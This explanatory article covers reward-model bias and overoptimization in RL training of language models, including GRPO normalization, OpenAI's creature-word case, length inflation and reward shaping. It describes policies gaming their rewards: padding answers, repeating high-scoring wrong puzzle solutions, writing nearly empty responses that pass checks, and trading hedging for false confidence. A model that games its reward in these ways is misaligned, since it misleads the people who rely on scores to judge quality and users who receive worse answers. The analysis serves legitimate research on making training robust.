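Suppose four good answers to one prompt score 0.990, 0.991, 0.992 and 0.993. Their mean is 0.9915 and their standard deviation is about 0.0011.

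| Score | Advantage in GRPO | Without dividing by the standard deviation | After rounding every score to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.990 | −1.34 | −0.0015 | 0 |
| 0.991 | −0.45 | −0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.992 | +0.45 | +0.0005 | 0 |
| 0.993 | +1.34 | +0.0015 | 0 |

The division makes these advantages as large as if the scores had been 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Over many groups, any consistent bias in these differences adds up. Suppose a share f of answers has some feature, such as a bulleted list, that adds a small bonus b to the score, and the rest of the score varies with standard deviation s. In a large group, answers with the feature then get an average advantage that is higher by

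b / √(s² + f(1 − f)b²).

If half the answers have the feature and s is ten times b, the difference is 0.1. If s is zero, the difference is 2 however small b is, the same as the difference between right and wrong answers in an evenly split group. A bias that hardly matters early in training can therefore become the main influence on training once the answers are alike in everything else the score measures.

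In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) blame this magnification for style problems in image generators. When they trained with one reward model, the score kept rising while the pictures became unnaturally dark. With another, the colors became oversaturated. To fix this, they compare the images in a group pair by pair and use each image's share of wins as its reward.

This reduced the problem, likely because pairwise comparisons can be more reliable than separate scores when two images are close in quality. Smaller advantages are probably not the reason. If the comparisons agreed with the four scores above, the shares of wins would be 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, and GRPO would turn them into the same advantages as before.

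Yu (2026), in *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical*, tested the division directly, using a hand-written length penalty instead of a reward model. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model earned 1 for a correct answer to a grade-school math problem and 0 for a wrong one, minus up to 0.3 for length. When every answer in a group was wrong, the division gave the shortest ones large advantages, and accuracy fell from about 72% to an average of 8% within 40 steps. In a run without the division, accuracy ended at 72%.

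A 7-billion-parameter model on harder problems ended at 0% with the division and 67.5% without it. Most of these results come from single runs, but the differences are very large. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) formally states the same effect for groups in which every attempt fails. The arithmetic is the same whether the nearly equal answers are all bad or all good.

### Creature words in ChatGPT

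OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a style reward that changed the vocabulary of several models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and use of "gremlin" by 52%. When the words became even more common with GPT-5.4, OpenAI traced them to an optional "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

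The instructions explain part of this difference. To see whether training had contributed, OpenAI compared rollouts that contained a creature word with rollouts of the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for the rollouts with creature words. OpenAI doesn't report how much higher. If the trainer normalized rewards within groups, even a very small difference could have been enough to reinforce the creature words.

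OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but creature words became more frequent by nearly the same proportion without them. When a word is rare, equal proportional increases in its frequency correspond to nearly equal shifts in its logit. Training apparently made these words more likely regardless of the instructions, much as training on hard math problems lengthened answers to easy ones.

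The habit could then spread through reused outputs. Developers often include a model's responses in the data for later supervised fine-tuning. Training on these responses reinforces any verbal tics in them, so the tics can persist without any reward. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as related tics.

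OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored creature words and filtered the training data. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it used creature words more than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool Codex to suppress them. GPT-5.5's training had begun before the reward was removed and the data filtered, so the increase could come from the old reward, the reused examples or both.

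OpenAI does not report that the models' task reward had saturated. In this case, the reward kept favoring a style and training moved the models toward it, so the case is not evidence that style drifts when nothing rewards it.

### Longer answers

The best-documented effect of reward models on style is that answers get longer. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models with PPO on three kinds of task. On general questions from the WebGPT dataset, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. To separate length from quality, they compared answers of similar length from before and after training. Only 2% of the increase in reward came from higher scores at the same length, compared with 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

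A policy rewarded only for closeness to a target length beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons. The policy trained on the reward model's learned score beat it in 58%, but its answers averaged 230 tokens, compared with 118 for the length-only policy. Language models judged these comparisons and may have had a length bias of their own.

The effect persists in newer models. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and a recent reward model. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark, average answer length doubled from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens while the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. A 4-billion-parameter model also improved on Arena-Hard-Auto, but on AlpacaEval, another benchmark, its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens and its score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

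A length bias can also come from preference data that a company collects itself. In *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026), Tsymboi, Stoianov and colleagues describe a model that handles 116 million requests a month for a company's internal applications. Adding the company's own preference data to the reward model lengthened answers on an internal benchmark from 286 to 362 tokens and lowered the benchmark score from 70.7 to 68.6.

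Some reward models favor short answers over long ones. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested how often reward models scored a correct solution to a grade-school math problem above an incorrect one. Four recent models did so in 75 to 85% of cases when the correct solution was concise, but in only 56 to 71% when it was wordy. An older model, DeBERTa, showed the opposite pattern, with 50% for concise solutions and 84% for wordy ones. After a correction for length bias, DeBERTa was right less than half the time for both kinds of solution, so most of its apparent accuracy had come from favoring longer solutions.

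### When the score rises and quality falls

A reward model's errors may matter little at first and more as the policy changes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. Smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and a policy then trained on a proxy's score. As the proxy score kept rising, the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score followed

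R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β are constants that depend on the proxy model.

The formula peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and falls back to zero at e times that distance. By then the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak, and all of the improvement is gone. This is an extrapolation from a fitted curve, but the formula does not level off.

Simple noise in the proxy can't explain the decline. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors are independent of quality and both are normally distributed, the gold score keeps rising with the proxy score, but more slowly. For quality to fall, the errors must behave differently, for example by growing larger on unusual answers that the policy gives more often as training continues.

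More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K is the allowed KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the starting policy no longer raises the limit. With p = 1, increasing M from 1,000 to a million raises the part of the limit set by the data by only about 40%.

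Their experiments used proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and the predicted shape fit the results well. The theory assumes that a comparison gives information only about the responses in it, but real reward models can generalize to similar responses.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *(N, K)-Puzzle*, compared a reward model's learned score with the true reward on the same task. A model with 124 million parameters had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target, such as 24 from 2, 3, 4 and 6. The true reward was 1 for a correct solution, 0.1 for one that only had the right format and 0 otherwise. Under PPO with the true reward, accuracy kept improving on both familiar and new types of puzzle. With the learned score, accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below its starting level.

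The reward model had looked reliable beforehand on familiar puzzle types. When it picked the best of five answers from the starting model, 60.0% of its choices were correct, compared with 61.9% for the true reward. It fell further behind the true reward on new types with 20 answers to choose from, where 12.7% of its choices were correct, compared with 26.9%.

In a run without regularization, accuracy quickly dropped to zero. A correct solution to one puzzle scored 6.03, while a wrong solution to another, which reached 23 instead of 24, scored 4.20. Late in training, the policy settled on wrong answers with moderately high scores like this. The main comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because the two PPO runs used different learning rates and batch sizes, but it still shows that a long run doesn't necessarily damage a policy when the reward is accurate.

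### Giving the score a ceiling

If a score has no natural maximum, the trainer can impose one. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use the reward

σ(r − r_ref),

where r is the response's score, r_ref is the score of a reference response and σ is now the function from the Bradley–Terry model, called the sigmoid. The reward is thus the probability that the response beats the reference. For a response level with the reference, one more point of score adds 0.23 to the reward. For a response already six points ahead, it adds 0.0016.

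They compared this with other treatments of the score in PPO runs on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The table gives length-adjusted win rates against the starting model after one pass through the data.

| Reward | Win rate | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50% | 899 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| Score clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0% | 3,096 |
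| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 1,556 |
| Score rescaled to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 1,207 |

The log-sigmoid takes the logarithm of the sigmoid and uses a high-scoring reference. It can't rise above zero but has no lower limit, so a bad answer can receive a very large negative reward. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards make the value network's predictions unstable, which makes PPO's updates too aggressive.

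Boundedness alone doesn't explain the results, since clipping also limits the reward at any given moment. But the clipping limits move with the running mean, so they can rise along with the scores. Rescaling also uses a moving range, but it did almost as well as the sigmoid, possibly because rescaling shrinks the whole reward and so makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. Raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate in the experiments, while the reward model's score fell.

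The sigmoid mainly prevented collapse and did little to raise a run's best result. Qwen3-4B-Base improved steadily even with the raw score. The benefit was also smaller under GRPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to its lack of a value network.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation can also maintain training pressure after a sigmoid saturates. Suppose four answers score 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 points above the reference. The sigmoid compresses their rewards into a range of 0.0006, but GRPO rescales them to advantages of −1.39, −0.40, +0.49 and +1.30, close to the −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34 they would have had without the sigmoid. This may be why answers doubled in length in Li and colleagues' experiment even though it used a sigmoid.

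A threshold avoids this problem. Tsymboi and colleagues first trained a model to follow instructions using only automatic checks, and it learned to write nearly empty responses that passed them. They then penalized responses that passed the checks but scored below the average of a stronger model's responses to the same prompt. Scoring further above that average brings no extra reward. If every response in a group passes the checks and scores above the average, the rewards can therefore all be equal, leaving no differences for GRPO to amplify.

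### Length corrections and early stopping

Li and colleagues correct for length by multiplying the reward by

1/(1 + αℓ/ℓ̄),

where ℓ is the answer's length and ℓ̄ is the group's average length. Take a group split evenly between answers of 1,000 and 2,000 tokens, with α at 0.33, the value they chose. A long answer then needs a reward about 18% higher than a short one's to come out even. Since the sigmoid can't exceed 1, a long answer can no longer win once the short ones earn more than about 0.85. The sigmoid and the correction together give verbosity a stopping point that the sigmoid alone doesn't provide under GRPO.

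With this correction, Qwen3-8B's answers averaged 1,178 tokens, almost the same as before training, and its Arena-Hard-Auto score reached 92.8, compared with 90.6 without the correction. Answers grew early in training, then shrank once performance had stabilized. Tsymboi and colleagues also multiply the reward by a length penalty based on the length of a larger model's answer to the same prompt, and combine this with a stronger KL penalty.

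Correcting for length can shift the pressure onto another feature. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. As they strengthened the penalty, average length fell from 204 to 170 tokens. The model's average stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, while its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels.

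They suggest that the penalty discourages hedging, which takes extra words and tends to score poorly with reward models. This run would have looked successful if only length had been checked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar limit in methods such as DPO, where a length correction did not prevent the eventual decline in quality and may have made it worse.

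Early stopping limits every kind of bias, provided the trainer knows when to stop. The raw proxy score doesn't show when to stop, because it keeps rising after quality has peaked. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a KL penalty had much the same effect as early stopping, since the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point.

Fu and colleagues found that their sigmoid reward levelled off while the win rate was still high, so the plateau could signal when to stop. The win rate also stayed high for a second pass through the data, so the exact stopping point mattered less. But the sigmoid would level off for any policy whose score was far enough above the reference, even if that score came from padding, so the plateau is only as reliable as the reward model's scores at that point.

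### Errors that do little harm

Some errors in a learned score hardly affect training. Shang and colleagues classify reward errors as harmful, benign or beneficial by which answers gain probability under policy gradient. Overrating an answer is usually benign if its inflated score is still below the policy's average score at the start of training. With exact gradients, the policy's average score never falls during training, so the answer's advantage stays negative. For example, if the average starts at 0, raising a terrible answer's score from −3 to −1 makes little difference.

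Underrating mediocre answers can be beneficial, and the number puzzle may be an example of the harm from overrating them. Its reward model gave near misses fairly high scores, and the policy ended up repeating them. A reward model that scored every wrong answer equally low might have worked better, even if people would consider some of those answers closer to correct.

The biases toward creature words and long answers are not benign in this sense, because they raise the scores of answers that are already good, and the policy produces such answers often enough for training to reinforce them. Shang and colleagues also assume plain policy gradient on a single prompt, so their theory doesn't cover the extra weight that GRPO can give to small errors.

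They used the theory to change how they evaluate reward models. The usual measure, ranking accuracy, counts every wrongly ordered pair of answers equally. Versions that account for how much each mistake would harm training typically better predicted a language model's performance after reinforcement learning, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.
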